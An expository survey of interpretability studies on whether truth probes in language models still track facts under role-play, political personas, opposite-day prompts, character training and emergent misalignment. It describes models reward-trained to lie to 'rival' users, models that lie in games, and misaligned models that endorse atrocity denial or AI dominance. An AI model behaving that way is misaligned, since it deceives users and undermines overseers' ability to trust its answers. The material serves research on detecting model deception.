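The remedy from the two-feature example, labelling cases where the two verdicts conflict, is easy to apply in these stories because the narrator states the facts outside the character's point of view. When a model speaks as the character, no narrator states the facts. If the activations still contain them, they must come from what the network learned in training.

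## How the truth reading changes when a prompt or conversation gives the model a role

In a chat, a model can take on a character because a user asks it to or because the conversation gradually draws it into one. Lampinen and colleagues tracked a truth direction in Google's chat model Gemma 3 27B as this happened.

### Opposite day

Their probe classifies answers instead of statements. They collected yes/no questions such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?", balanced so that "yes" and "no" were correct equally often. They ran each question as a contrast pair, once ending in "Yes" and once in "No", and recorded the model's activation at that word. They fitted a logistic regression to these activations to separate correct answers from wrong ones.

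To follow the probe through a conversation, they computed a margin:

margin = sum over all questions of [score(correct answer) − score(wrong answer)]

Suppose that "No", the correct answer to the question about sound in space, scores +3 and "Yes" scores −2, so the question adds 5 to the margin. If a prompt changes the scores to −1 and +2, the question adds −3. Shifting both scores equally doesn't change the margin, so if both dropped by 2 points, the question would still add 5. A negative margin means that wrong answers outscored correct ones overall, but the correct answer may still score higher on some questions.

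In the first prompt they tried, the user announces that it is opposite day and asks for the opposite of the real answer to every question. In two sample exchanges that follow, the model says that the Fortune 500 companies are all based in Antarctica and that the Earth is larger than the Sun. The margin on new science questions fell sharply after the announcement and turned negative over the two samples. A direction fitted to questions about ethics also flipped, and both flips appeared again in Qwen3 14B, though with more noise. Gemma's own answers to general questions fell from 99.0% correct with no prompt to 11.8% with this one.

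None of the three readings predicts this flip. The game provides no evidence about sound or the Sun, so the network's credence should not change. Expert opinion hasn't changed either, and people who play opposite day still believe the real answers. Only the answer the conversation calls for has changed. Lampinen and colleagues suspected this too. Chat models learn to answer factually, so in ordinary chats a probe can't distinguish the true answer from the one the model treats as the right response.

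They therefore trained a more robust probe by adding opposite-day versions of the general questions to the training data, still labelling every answer by the facts. This applies the remedy from the two-feature example, because the answer the conversation calls for is correct in ordinary chats and wrong on opposite day. They used this probe for the rest of their experiments.

### Conversations that reverse the reading on their own subject

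The researchers then replayed two long conversations to Gemma as if it had taken part in them. One was a published exchange with another model about whether it was conscious, with that model's name changed to Gemma's. The other was a script in which a model explains the spiritual power of chakras and eventually describes itself as a god. At various points they asked general questions and questions about the conversation's subject, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (subjective conscious experiences). They counted a denial as the correct answer to that question.

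| Questions about | Conversation so far | Gemma's own answers correct | Sturdier probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | None | 99.0% | Favours the correct answers |
| General facts | Opposite day | 11.8% | Favours the correct answers |
| General facts | Consciousness | 95.0% | Favours the correct answers |
| General facts | Chakras | 95.0% | Favours the correct answers |
| Consciousness | None | 86.4% | Favours the correct answers |
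| Consciousness | Consciousness | 36.4% | Favours the wrong answers |
| Chakras | None | 77.8% | Favours the correct answers |
| Chakras | Chakras | 0% | Favours the wrong answers |

The reversal appeared in every layer where the probe could detect truth reliably, starting around layers 24 to 26. The results were similar when Gemma wrote its own replies in the consciousness conversation instead of reading replies written by another model.

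The chakras conversation is better evidence than the one about qualia, because nobody knows for certain whether a language model has experiences. A change in the probe's output on qualia might only show that the network never had a firm view. Questions about chakras have clearer answers, and Gemma answered most of them correctly before the conversation and none of them after it.

### Switching sides

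In another script, two copies of a language model argue about whether they are conscious, one for and one against. After a few turns, the probe's reading swung back and forth depending on which side Gemma was playing. The researchers also added one exchange to the end of the chakras conversation. In it, the user reveals that the model is being evaluated, and the model criticizes its earlier replies. This moved the margin on chakra questions most of the way back towards the correct answers, though it stayed below zero.

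The same exchange shrank the margin on general questions, but Gemma still answered 94.8% of them correctly. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that a model playing the critic of its own work may become less confident in its next answers, but they didn't test this.

Stories had much less effect. In these tests, the user asks for a science-fiction story, the model responds with one, and then the factual questions follow. A story about a civilization inside the Sun left the reading almost unchanged. A story about a language model, also named Gemma, that became conscious shifted it a little more, but far less than the conversation about consciousness did. The researchers attribute the difference to stories being openly fictional. This is plausible, but the stories and the conversations also differ in wording and in who makes the claims. A cleaner test would put the same sentences about consciousness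 into both.

Gemma 3 12B showed similar but weaker reversals, and Gemma 3 4B showed little change. The 4B model may be worse at using long conversations in general, so this doesn't establish that larger scale itself makes the truth reading less stable.

Contrast-consistent search, which uses no labels, did worse than the supervised probe. Of 100 runs, the researchers kept the 70 that were at least 90% accurate on general questions in a fresh chat. After the long conversations, many of those 70 did worse than chance even on general questions.

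Steering also became less predictable. The researchers fitted a separate direction at the word before the answer. Adding it in a fresh chat pushed Gemma towards "yes". After the chakras conversation, it pushed Gemma towards "no" on the chakra questions, but in the consciousness conversation it still pushed towards "yes". Because this direction comes from a different position in the text, the experiment doesn't show whether the network uses the direction the main probe reads.

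### What the replayed conversations say about the three readings

Lampinen and colleagues interpret these results as role-play, not as a change in what the model knows or believes. Their co-author Murray Shanahan has argued for this account of chatbots elsewhere. The quick swings in the staged argument support this interpretation, since a network's stored knowledge is unlikely to change back and forth from one message to the next. But if the network's knowledge stayed the same while the reading reversed, the direction can't represent that knowledge alone. The role-play interpretation therefore allows the network to have stable credences but implies that this direction doesn't measure them.

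Most of the results fit the view that truth directions represent a speaker's belief. A spiritual teacher who claims to be a god believes in chakras but also knows that sound can't cross a vacuum, so the truth reading should reverse for claims about chakras and stay the same for general science. Almost any character would agree with the general science claims, so the stable readings on them are weaker evidence that the directions represent the network's own belief than they seem. The stories also fit, because people who write science fiction don't usually believe it. The staged argument fits less well, since a debater can defend a position without believing it.

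The reference reading does worst here, because what is written about chakras in textbooks doesn't change during a conversation. A defender could say that the direction represents the judgment of whichever source the conversation makes relevant, which is now a community of spiritual teachers. But the reference reading would then make the same predictions as the speaker reading.

A fourth possibility is that the probe tracks the answer the model would give. In the table, the probe agrees with Gemma's own answers in every row except opposite day, which the researchers had trained the probe to resist. That row rules out the simplest version of this possibility, in which the sturdier probe reads only which answer the conversation calls for. It doesn't rule out a direction that ignores opposite day but still responds to other reasons for answering falsely.

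### Contested claims under political prompts

A one-sentence prompt can change the truth reading. In *Persona Perspectives*, Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026) told models, mainly Llama 3.1 8B, to "Respond as an American liberal Democrat" or "Respond as an American conservative Republican", and compared these prompts with an empty one.

The researchers fitted three truth probes on settled facts, without giving the model a persona. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini wrote 4,596 true statements from Wikipedia articles and a minimally altered false version of each, such as one that calls *2001: A Space Odyssey* a romantic comedy. They held out 230 complete articles for testing. The learned probe was a logistic regression on the whole activation. The feature probe used only eight features from a sparse autoencoder. The word probe combined the model's representations of chosen words, with words such as "true" and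 "accurate" on one side and "false" and "mistaken" on the other, so that it couldn't learn accidental differences between the true and false sentences.

All three were 94% to 99% accurate on the held-out facts with no persona. They stayed accurate under both political prompts, except for the feature probe, which fell from 97% to 88% under the conservative prompt.

Kozlowski and colleagues then applied the same fixed probes to 360 contested claims on 12 topics, including climate change, COVID-19 and election integrity. Half were claims that liberals would be expected to endorse, and half were claims that conservatives would. The medians for the claims expected of liberals were:

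| Probe | No persona | Liberal prompt | Conservative prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned probe | 86% | 98% | Well below 50% |
| Feature probe | 68% | 75% | Well below 50% |

The word probe's median also fell well below 50% under the conservative prompt. For the claims expected of conservatives, all three probes gave much lower probabilities under the liberal prompt than under the conservative one, but many of these claims scored as false under both. This matches Llama's answers, which tend to endorse the liberal claims when it has no persona and rarely deny that climate change is real even when it has a conservative one.

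The outputs of probes for moral acceptability, fitted in the same way to uncontroversial actions, changed more. For actions expected to appeal to conservatives, on topics such as gun ownership and abortion, the three probes' median probabilities of "acceptable" were between 3% and 21% under the liberal prompt and between 67% and 97% under the conservative one.

The researchers repeated the test with the learned and word probes on seven more models of 4 to 70 billion parameters. The gap between the two personas appeared about 40% to 50% of the way through the networks and was generally similar in neighbouring layers after that. In one case, the learned truth probe on conservative claims in Gemma 3 4B, the difference was statistically significant in the wrong direction. This is also the model that showed little change in the replayed conversations.

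The study has two weaknesses for the present question. GPT-5-mini labelled which side would endorse each claim, and Kozlowski and colleagues treat these labels as guesses about partisans. Labelling errors would mostly shrink the difference between the personas, so they are unlikely to have created it. A more serious weakness is that many contested claims have no agreed answer. "Massive voter fraud occurred in the 2020 election" is false, but other claims depend on values or disputed evidence, and the medians mix the two kinds. Where the evidence is mixed, training may do little to favour either answer, so the persona could determine the reading without overriding a belief the network already had.

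### Whether approval leaks into truth

Kozlowski and colleagues also measured how personas change the relationships between concepts, which suggests one way a role could change the truth reading. They built an axis for each of 33 contrasts, such as good–bad, by averaging the differences between the activations for ten pairs of opposite words. They compared axes by cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular directions and −1 for opposite ones. With no persona, the liberal–conservative axis was nearly perpendicular to the good–bad axis. The "liberal" end had a similarity of 0.39 to "good" under the liberal prompt, and the "conservative" end had a similarity of 0.47 to "good" under the conservative prompt.

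These changes resemble real differences between partisans. The researchers trained simple word-association models separately on liberal and on conservative news, podcasts and campaign emails. For Llama 3.1 8B, the differences in axis similarities between the two personas correlated at 0.67 with the differences between the two word models. This is good evidence that the network has learned how each side associates ideas and uses this when playing a partisan, as Andreas's account of inferred authors predicts.

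Giving the model a persona makes truth probes harder to interpret. If a truth direction overlaps even slightly with approval, a claim the persona approves of could score as truer even if the network doesn't represent anyone as believing it. The word probe is somewhat protected from this because it uses words such as "verified" and "factual". But people often call claims factual because they like them, and a network trained on partisan text would learn that association too.

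### Probes that follow the answer the model is about to give

The rival explanation is especially hard to rule out in the political experiment, because its probes read the last token of the prompt, where the network is preparing its reply. If a conservative persona is about to reject a claim, the score could be low whether the probe reads the persona's belief or the coming answer. Poulis and colleagues faced the same ambiguity when a question asking for a judgment changed their truth direction.

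In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) built a game that separates the truth from the answer the model is supposed to give. A system prompt states a secret value, 0 or 1, and a user who claims to be an ally or a rival asks for it. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. It replies with one of two letters, and the letters and their meanings change on every trial, so no fixed output corresponds to the truth.

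On ally trials, the secret and the called-for answer are always the same, so a probe fitted to these trials could be reading either. On rival trials they are always opposites, so a probe that ranks the secrets correctly ranks the called-for answers backwards, and its AUROCs for the two add up to 1.

Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B on the game with rewards until it lied on every rival trial tested. At the final layer, a probe fitted to ally trials had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the secret on rival trials, and therefore 0.994 for the answer the game called for. A probe fitted to both kinds of trial, with the secret as the label, scored 1.000 on the same activations. The model had neither learned to hide the truth in its activations nor stopped representing it, though the 0.006 alone might suggest either.

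The probe couldn't have scored 1.000 from the called-for answer and the user's role alone, because the secret equals the called-for answer for an ally and its opposite for a rival, and no weighted sum of the two can express that. But the prompt states the secret, so the probe may be reading a stored copy of those words. When the model had to work out the secret by comparing two quantities, a probe fitted to both kinds of trial stayed at chance up to layer 16 and reached 1.000 only in deeper layers. That is better evidence that the network computes the answer, though the models in this version didn't lie reliably. The probe fitted to both kinds of trial also had about twice as many training examples, including labelled lies.

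The probe fitted to ally trials did not always give inverted readings on rival trials. In earlier layers it often read the secret correctly, and it began to follow the answer the prompt called for only in later layers. In two models that gave every rival the same value whatever the secret was, it still scored 0.815 and 0.969 at the final layer. So a probe fitted to this ambiguous training data can follow the answer, but it doesn't always do so.

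### Whether the truth survives a flipped reading

The more robust Gemma probe applies the same kind of remedy as Jayabahu's mixed fitting to one way of answering falsely. A fixed probe of this kind can still fail in a new setting while the truth remains readable. Jayabahu took directions fitted to games that state the secret and tested them on games where the model had to work it out. One direction's AUROC fell to 0.282 on a reward-trained Gemma-2-9B, while a probe refitted to the new game reached 1.000.

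The reversed margin after the chakras conversation could be a failure of the same kind. Lampinen and colleagues kept their probe fixed, so the reversal shows that the activations moved relative to it, but the correct answers could still be readable along another direction. They could check this by fitting a new probe to answers given after the conversation, labelled by whether they are factually correct, and testing it on new questions and other conversations.

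von Klinski and colleagues come closest to that test. They gave Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B and Llama 3.3 70B system prompts such as "You are a staunch flat-earther." The 15 characters came from real subcultures, fiction and the history of science, and each one answered about 100 questions on which its beliefs contradict settled facts. The researchers collected a false answer from each character and a true answer to the same question from the default assistant.

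Comparing the two answers under their own prompts is an easy test, because a probe could succeed by recognizing the prompt. So the researchers also placed both answers after the character's prompt, where a probe can't use the prompt to tell them apart. The true answer is then the one the character wouldn't give, so a probe that follows the character's belief, the likely answer or the instruction to play the character should score below 0.5.

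They also built three tests, each separating truth from one possible confound. In the probability test, a long run of rewarded wrong answers makes another wrong answer more likely than the right one. In the belief test, a character such as Nora privately believes a falsehood that the model doesn't have to repeat. In the compliance test, the system prompt sets a requirement, such as square brackets, that the wrong sum meets and the right sum doesn't. The table gives AUROCs for Gemma 3 27B, the model used for the replayed conversations.

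| Probe fitted to | Each answer after its own prompt | Both answers after the character's prompt | Probability | Private belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain true and false statements | 0.840 | 0.823 | 0.956 | 0.906 | 0.050 |
| The same statements as chat replies | 0.735 | 0.668 | 0.836 | 0.000 | 0.035 |
| Instructions to be honest or untruthful | 0.982 | 0.201 | 0.870 | 0.601 | 0.000 |
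| Chat replies plus questions with a forced wrong answer | 0.945 | 0.900 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.988 |

The probe fitted to honest and untruthful instructions scores best on the easy test, but its ranking reverses when both answers follow the character's prompt. The probe fitted to plain statements does well on most tests, but it almost always ranks a wrong sum in the correct brackets above a correct sum in the wrong brackets, so it tracks something like obedience rather than anyone's beliefs about arithmetic.

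The researchers built the probe in the last row themselves, and its training data included questions with a system prompt that demands the wrong answer, such as "always answer with No" when the correct answer is "Yes". It scored 0.900 or more in all three models when both the true and false answers came after the character's prompt. This is strong evidence against the view that a network playing a character represents only what that character believes. It also shows that not every truth probe tracks which answer is likely, because the true answers in this test are the ones the character would be unlikely to give. However, the true answers come from a careful assistant and the false ones from a zealot, so they also differ in tone, and part of the score could reflect that.

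Individual results vary more than the averages. The second probe in the table followed Nora's private belief in every case on Gemma 3 27B, but a probe built the same way scored a perfect 1.000 on Gemma 4 31B. The researchers' own probe did worst on fictional characters, with its AUROC falling to 0.693 for a wizard from the Harry Potter books on Gemma 3 27B. Von Klinski and colleagues suggest that long descriptions of fictional worlds in the training text may have entangled their facts with those of the real world.

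Prompts also barely changed the truth reading in the experiments with historical figures, but Sturgeon and colleagues scored statements in the user's turn, not the model's answers.

It is unclear why the sturdier probe of Lampinen and colleagues reversed on the same model, even though both groups had trained their probes on deliberately wrong answers. The subject matter doesn't seem to explain it, because Von Klinski and colleagues' characters include an astrologer and a life coach who teaches that thoughts create reality. On Gemma 3 27B, their probe scored 0.999 and 0.843 for these two when both answers followed the character's prompt. The two probes read different tokens, and a bare "Yes" or "No" gives a probe less information than a full sentence. The role-play also differed in length. Von Klinski and colleagues used a one-line prompt and a single question, whereas the chakras conversation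 gave Gemma pages of earlier claims that appeared to be its own. Running Von Klinski and colleagues' probe after that conversation would show whether the difference lies in the probe or in the length of the role-play.

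## Historical figures, character training and what a model represents as true

In the chakras conversation, Gemma read pages of text promoting the claims before the researchers tested them, so we can't tell from it how much a role alone changes the truth reading. Sturgeon and colleagues tested this most directly so far by having models play historical figures and measuring how a truth probe scored claims that the figures believed but that are false today.

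Historical figures suit this test because we have a record of their beliefs. We know fairly well what Charles Darwin thought in 1882, for example, and a modern model has learned the facts that have since replaced his errors. Nobody really knows what Voldemort is supposed to think is true, as Sturgeon and colleagues point out in a blog post about the study.

### Falsehoods that Darwin believed and falsehoods he rejected

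The researchers sorted claims by whether they are true today and whether the figure would have accepted them. Their examples for Darwin include the aether, a substance that physicists of his time thought carried light.

| | Darwin would accept it | Darwin would reject it |
|---|---|---|
| False today | The luminiferous aether transmits light | The Sun orbits the Earth |
| True today | Species evolve by natural selection | The continents drift across the Earth |

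The study mainly compares the two kinds of false claim. If the probe tracks only the network's credence, having the model play Darwin should change neither score. If it tracks Darwin's beliefs, the aether claim's score should rise, but the Sun claim's score should not.

The study has 15 main characters. Ten are real people, including Thucydides, Ada Lovelace, Marie Curie and Richard Nixon, and five are types, such as a Victorian spiritualist and a 1930s radio engineer. For each character, a language model wrote 120 claims of each kind, half about the character's field and half about general knowledge of the period.

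The two lists of falsehoods cover the same topics but contain different kinds of claims. The instructions called for superseded theories and mainstream errors in one list, and for invented events, plain mistakes and already debunked ideas in the other. Many old books assert that the aether exists, but none report the invented events. A probe that responds to how much old text supports a claim could therefore tell the lists apart without any information about Darwin.

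### Four ways to give a model a role

The researchers ran their main experiments on Llama 3.3 70B and repeated the important ones on Qwen 3 8B. Their simplest method was a system prompt describing the character's identity, period, way of speaking and limits of knowledge. They also tried putting up to 32 questions and answers about the character's life in the prompt, without naming the character. In persona fine-tuning, they trained the model on 300 answers that another model had written in character.

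The most intensive method, Open Character Training, starts from a short description of the character's voice and worldview. The researchers trained the model to prefer answers that fit this description over its ordinary answers, then trained it further on self-descriptions written as the character.

Llama took on the character's identity in 100% of its answers with the system prompt and in 98% after persona fine-tuning. With 32 examples it did so only 50% of the time, because it readily took on the identities of famous figures but never those of the more obscure ones. A small change in the probe's scores under the system prompt or fine-tuning therefore can't be due to the model failing to take on the role.

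For comparison, the researchers tested models with emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of harmful data, here bad medical advice, makes a model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. After this training, 6% of Llama's and 10% of Qwen's answers to open-ended questions were misaligned, compared with none before.

### How far the scores moved

The truth probe was a logistic regression fitted to 1,600 of Marks and Tegmark's simple true and false statements. To test a claim, the researchers put it in the user's turn of a chat and read the activation at its last token, usually at layer 56 of Llama's 80 layers and layer 24 of Qwen. They then converted the score to the calibrated scale from the two-feature example, which runs from 0 for an average falsehood to 1 for an average truth:

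calibrated score = (score − average false score) / (average true score − average false score)

The lift is the calibrated score after an intervention minus the calibrated score before it. Because fine-tuning can rotate the truth direction, the researchers fitted a new probe to each fine-tuned model. They used the original probe when they changed only the prompt.

They also tested how firmly models held to a claim. In one test, they made the model assert the claim and had the user reply, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." In the other, they asked a question whose answer depends on the claim. The table gives the results, with behavioural results for Llama only. The lifts for emergent misalignment are for claims that deny historical atrocities or praise the people responsible, but its behavioural rates cover all 13 categories of claim in that part of the study.

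| Training | Lift, Llama | Lift, Qwen | Stands by the claim when challenged | Reasons from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona fine-tuning | 0.05 | 0.04 | 14% | 34.5% |
| Character training | 0.12 | 0.09 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 0.15 | 56% | 82% |

The figures for character training don't measure quite the same thing as the others. The paper calls 0.12 a lift, but also reports it as the gap between believed and rejected falsehoods at layer 30. At layer 56, where the paper measures emergent misalignment, that gap is 0.20. The order of the three methods is therefore better supported than the sizes of the differences between them.

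The behaviour was specific to the character. Fine-tuned models defended 65% of the truths the figure accepted, but only 14% of the falsehoods the figure believed and 0.5% of those the figure rejected. Character-trained models defended 62% of the believed falsehoods and 13.5% of the rejected ones. One model fine-tuned as Darwin asserted that the aether carries light. When challenged, it gave up the belief but stayed in character, saying that he was no physicist and should not have spoken with such certainty.

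*How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that current measures can't distinguish a model that believes a claim from one that is role-playing the belief. A model character-trained as Darwin that defends the aether in these tests could simply be role-playing him more persistently.

### Why a small lift can go with a clear gap

The study also reports a gap for every method, which is the change in score for falsehoods the character believed minus the change for those it rejected. A positive gap means that the role shifted scores in favour of the falsehoods the character believed.

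| Method | Llama, original units | Characters with a positive gap, Llama | Qwen, calibrated, original probe | Llama, calibrated, new probe | Qwen, calibrated, new probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 0.86 | 15 of 15 | 0.033 | – | – |
| 32 examples | 0.46 | 15 of 15 | 0.033 | – | – |
| Persona fine-tuning | 0.93 | 15 of 15 | 0.089 | −0.029 | 0.047 |
| Character training | 0.56 | 14 of 15 | 0.050 | 0.201 | 0.089 |

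The gap of 0.93 for persona fine-tuning can't be compared directly with the lift of 0.05, because the 0.93 is in the probe's original units and the 0.05 is on the calibrated scale. Character training's gap of 0.56 in original units is about 0.04 on the calibrated scale when the original probe scores the statements. If the same conversion applies to fine-tuning, the average true and false statements are about 14 original units apart, and the 0.93 gap is about 0.07 on the calibrated scale.

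A gap can also open while every score falls. The following invented numbers reproduce the size of the reported results:

| Statement | Original units, before | Original units, after | Calibrated, before | Calibrated, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average truth | 8.00 | 6.00 | 1 | 1 |
| Falsehood the character believed | −0.70 | −2.00 | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| Falsehood the character rejected | −0.70 | −2.93 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
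| Average falsehood | −6.00 | −8.00 | 0 | 0 |

The believed falsehood fell by 1.30 and the rejected one by 2.23, so the gap is 0.93. The believed falsehood fell less than the averages did, which gives it a lift of 0.05. Both falsehoods remain well below the average truth. The real scores were similar: at layer 30, the system prompt lowered believed falsehoods by 0.91 units and rejected ones by 1.88. The consistent gap shows that the role shifts the truth reading toward the character's beliefs, but the small lift shows that it doesn't come close to making those beliefs read as true.

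Even before persona fine-tuning, the probe didn't score the believed falsehoods as strongly false. They averaged 0.43 on Llama after fine-tuning, a lift of 0.05, so they started at about 0.38. Perhaps the network assigns old theories some credence, or perhaps the probe responds to how often the training text asserted them. The study doesn't distinguish these possibilities.

The choice of probe changes which method seems to affect the model most deeply. With the original probe, persona fine-tuning produces a larger gap than character training on Qwen, and the same is true on Llama in original units. With a new probe for each model, character training produces the larger gap on both, and the fine-tuning gap disappears on Llama. The probe evidence that character training has a deeper effect than fine-tuning therefore depends on using new probes, though behavioural tests also support the claim.

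On Llama, part of the gap has nothing to do with the character. When Sturgeon and colleagues replaced the 32 biographical examples with neutral questions and answers, on subjects such as Antarctica, they still found a gap of 0.33 at layer 30. Examples from other characters' lives gave 0.67, and the matching examples gave 0.88. On Qwen, only the matching examples produced a positive gap. Llama also showed a gap for obscure characters whose identity it never adopted, so some of the effect on that model probably comes from the historical material in the prompt.

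### A separate direction for what the character would accept

The gap might arise because the truth probe partly measures what the character would endorse. To check, the researchers fitted another probe to separate believed falsehoods from rejected ones. It was 95.2% accurate, and its direction had a cosine similarity of −0.003 with the truth direction, so the two were almost perpendicular.

In the two-feature example, the truth probe learned the direction u + v, whose cosine similarity with the endorsement direction v is 0.45 when endorsement leaves a faint trace and 0.83 when it leaves a strong one. A value of −0.003 is far below both. One likely reason is that simple sentences about cities and translations don't vary in whether they state an outdated theory, so their labels wouldn't lead the truth probe to include that feature. If the network marks a claim as "something Darwin would accept"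 along a direction perpendicular to the truth direction, the mark doesn't change the truth score.

It is less clear that the second probe detects what Darwin would accept. The lists differ in kind, so the probe may only distinguish superseded theories from invented errors, and the paper's appendix calls the probe's direction an "era-topic" direction. When the researchers removed this direction from the activations of the character-trained models, 61% of the gap remained on Llama and 78% on Qwen. So most of the character training effect lies along the truth direction itself, whatever the second probe measures.

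Character training also lowered the scores of truths that the character would have rejected, such as continental drift for Darwin. On Llama, those scores fell by 0.146 more on the calibrated scale than the scores of truths the character accepted, and the model denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the untrained model did. Persona fine-tuning and prompting had no clear effect of this kind. A model that gives higher scores to the character's false beliefs, but not lower scores to the truths the character rejected, has adopted the character's worldview only in small part. Of the four methods, only character training on the larger model clearly makes both changes, but the original probe doesn't confirm the lower scores for rejected truths on Llama.

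### What emergent misalignment changes

The researchers scored the misaligned models on 13 categories of claim, with 200 pairs of true and false statements in each generated category. The table gives the lift of the false statements in five of these categories.

| Category of false claim | Qwen 2.5 14B | Qwen 3 8B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of historical atrocities | 0.41 | 0.16 | 0.29 |
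| Praise for those responsible | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.27 |
| Conspiracy theories | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| AI systems should dominate people | 0.03 | −0.10 | 0.12 |
| Simple facts, such as capital cities | 0.08 | −0.02 | 0.01 |

Training on bad medical advice changed the probe's reading most for claims about the Holocaust and dictators, and barely changed it for simple facts. General damage to the probe or to the model's knowledge doesn't easily explain this difference. The increase also grew with the amount of training, from 0.21 after 4,000 examples of bad medical advice to 0.28 after 7,049. It reached 0.51 in a model that was trained on three harmful datasets and gave misaligned answers 38% of the time. But scores on the control facts also rose in the most heavily trained models, so part of this increase isn't specific to atrocities.

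A second dataset, insecure computer code, gave a similar pattern in Qwen 2.5 14B. The lift for atrocity denial was 0.23, even though only 1.3% of the model's answers were misaligned. But the rating of claims that AI systems should dominate people fell by 0.36, so the models don't come to rate all evil claims as truer.

Many of these claims are as much judgments as statements of fact. "Adolf Hitler was a visionary leader" expresses approval, and the truth probe's training data contained nothing like it. Kozlowski and colleagues' findings suggest that approval might affect the truth score, which could explain some of the lift. Whether the Holocaust happened is closer to a pure question of fact, so the lift for Holocaust denial is better evidence.

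The behavioural tests don't match the probe closely here. The misaligned models often defended false claims in every category, including simple facts, where the probe had hardly moved. On Llama, they defended their falsehoods more often than ordinary truths (56% against 35%), so they weren't just refusing to back down from anything they had said.

*Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues, 2026) complicates the idea that a misaligned model has come to believe its falsehoods. The researchers trained Qwen3.6-27B on false but harmless claims about 12 topics in the news, one at a time. In one version the training answers asserted the falsehood, and in the other they described a world in which it was true. They then used a truth probe to measure how much higher the true fact still scored than the false one.

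With the plain assertions, models that still ranked the true fact highest were the most misaligned on unrelated questions. The correlation was 0.96 on one set of questions, excluding a claim about Pluto that didn't fit the pattern. Versions that described a coherent world led to less misalignment for 11 of the 12 claims. So misalignment accompanied a model stating something it still represented as false, rather than a change in belief.

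Both studies can be right because they scored different claims. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues scored the claim they had trained into the model, and Sturgeon and colleagues scored claims about atrocities, which did not appear in the medical data. One conjecture that fits both results is that training a model to say what it represents as false teaches it to speak as someone who says false and harmful things, and that the truth direction then partly reflects that speaker. Scoring both kinds of claim in the same models would be the obvious check, but nobody has done it yet.

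The effect may also be less stable than these numbers suggest. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) finds that emergent misalignment depends heavily on seemingly minor properties of the training data, such as response length, and that analyses of models' internals give only limited evidence of a stable signature. The same category moved most in all three misaligned models, but they were all trained on the same kind of medical data.

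### Choices that could change the result

The position of the claim matters most for interpreting the study. The claim is in the user's turn, so the speaker is the user, not Darwin, and the speaker reading would also predict a small lift. Sturgeon and colleagues report that the results hardly change when the claim is in the model's own turn, as in *Believe It or Not*. That would answer the objection, but the appendix they cite covers retrained probes and gives no figures for claims in the model's turn.

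When applied to statements in a chat, the plain-text probe ranked truths above falsehoods with an AUROC of 0.92 at layer 56 of Llama, but it did no better than chance at layers 24 to 30. Several results come from layer 30, including the 0.12 for character training and the comparisons with neutral examples, so they deserve less weight than the results from layer 56.

If training rotates the truth direction, the original probe may miss a real change, but a new probe may fit something else that training introduced. For emergent misalignment, the conclusion holds with either probe. On Llama, the original and new directions had a cosine similarity of 0.58, and the original probe gave a larger lift for atrocity denial (0.48) than the new probe (0.29).

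The result for character training is less clear. Its gap at layer 56 of Llama is 0.04 with the original probe, 0.20 with a new one, and 0.39 with the original direction and a recalculated scale. All three are positive, so only the size of the effect is in doubt. An old probe can still rank statements well after fine-tuning. The truth direction in *Social Priors*, fitted once to Qwen3-32B, separated true from false statements with AUROCs of 0.94 to 1.00 in 15 retrained versions of the model. But AUROC doesn't change when all scores shift by the same amount, so it can't show whether a probe's calibration still holds.

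The study scored persona training on old scientific errors and emergent misalignment on atrocity denial, so the difference between 0.05 and 0.28 could come partly from the claims. Scoring both kinds of model on both kinds of claim would remove this doubt. The researchers did match the amount of training by fine-tuning a character on Ada Lovelace's answers, with the same recipe and number of examples (7,049) as the misaligned models. The lift on Llama was then 0.17 for Lovelace and 0.44 for emergent misalignment. This supports the finding that emergent misalignment produces the larger lift, but it also shows that more training can triple the lift of a persona, and that two misaligned Llama models with the same amount of training can differ by 0.16.

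### Why other studies see the reading flip

Role-play barely changed the truth reading for Darwin's errors, but it reversed the reading for claims about chakras and changed it greatly for political claims. The three studies differ in several ways.

| Study | Role | Claims | Where the probe reads | Scale | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sturgeon and colleagues | Historical figure | Settled falsehoods | End of a claim in the user's turn | 0 for an average falsehood, 1 for an average truth | About 0.05 after fine-tuning |
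| Kozlowski and colleagues | Liberal or conservative | Contested political claims | End of the prompt, just before the reply | Probability of "true" | Median for liberal claims falls from 86% to well below 50% |
| Lampinen and colleagues | Spiritual teacher or conscious AI | The subject of the conversation | The model's own "Yes" or "No" | Sum of score differences | Wrong answers outscore correct ones |

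The political study's results match the historical study's on settled facts. The large swings in the political study came on contested claims. A plausible explanation is that the network has no firm estimate of these claims for a role to override, but no study has tested settled and contested claims with the same role, probe and scale.

The probability scale exaggerates the contrast. Suppose a role raises the score of every claim it favours by 2 units before the score becomes a probability. A settled falsehood at −7 rises to −5, and its probability goes from 0.1% to 0.7%. A contested claim at −1 rises to 1, and its probability goes from 27% to 73%. If the average truth and falsehood are 14 units apart, both claims have a calibrated lift of 2/14, or 0.14. The same shift can therefore look large as a change in probability and small as a calibrated lift.

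Scale can't explain the chakras result, because no conversion of units would turn a negative margin into a positive one. Where the probe reads may explain part of it. At the model's own "Yes", the network is processing an answer the character has just given. At the end of a user's statement, the network may not yet be preparing an answer. Kozlowski and colleagues found a related effect when they measured how much the two personas changed the relationships between concepts. Averaging activations over all tokens after the system prompt, instead of using only the last one, roughly halved the differences.

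Position alone probably isn't enough, though, because some of Von Klinski and colleagues' probes also read the model's own answers and didn't flip. The claims in the earlier text may matter more. The historical prompts describe how Darwin speaks and what he could have known, but unlike the chakras conversation, they don't have the speaker repeat the claims under test. A conversation in which Darwin defends the aether for several pages might also flip the reading, but no one has tested this.

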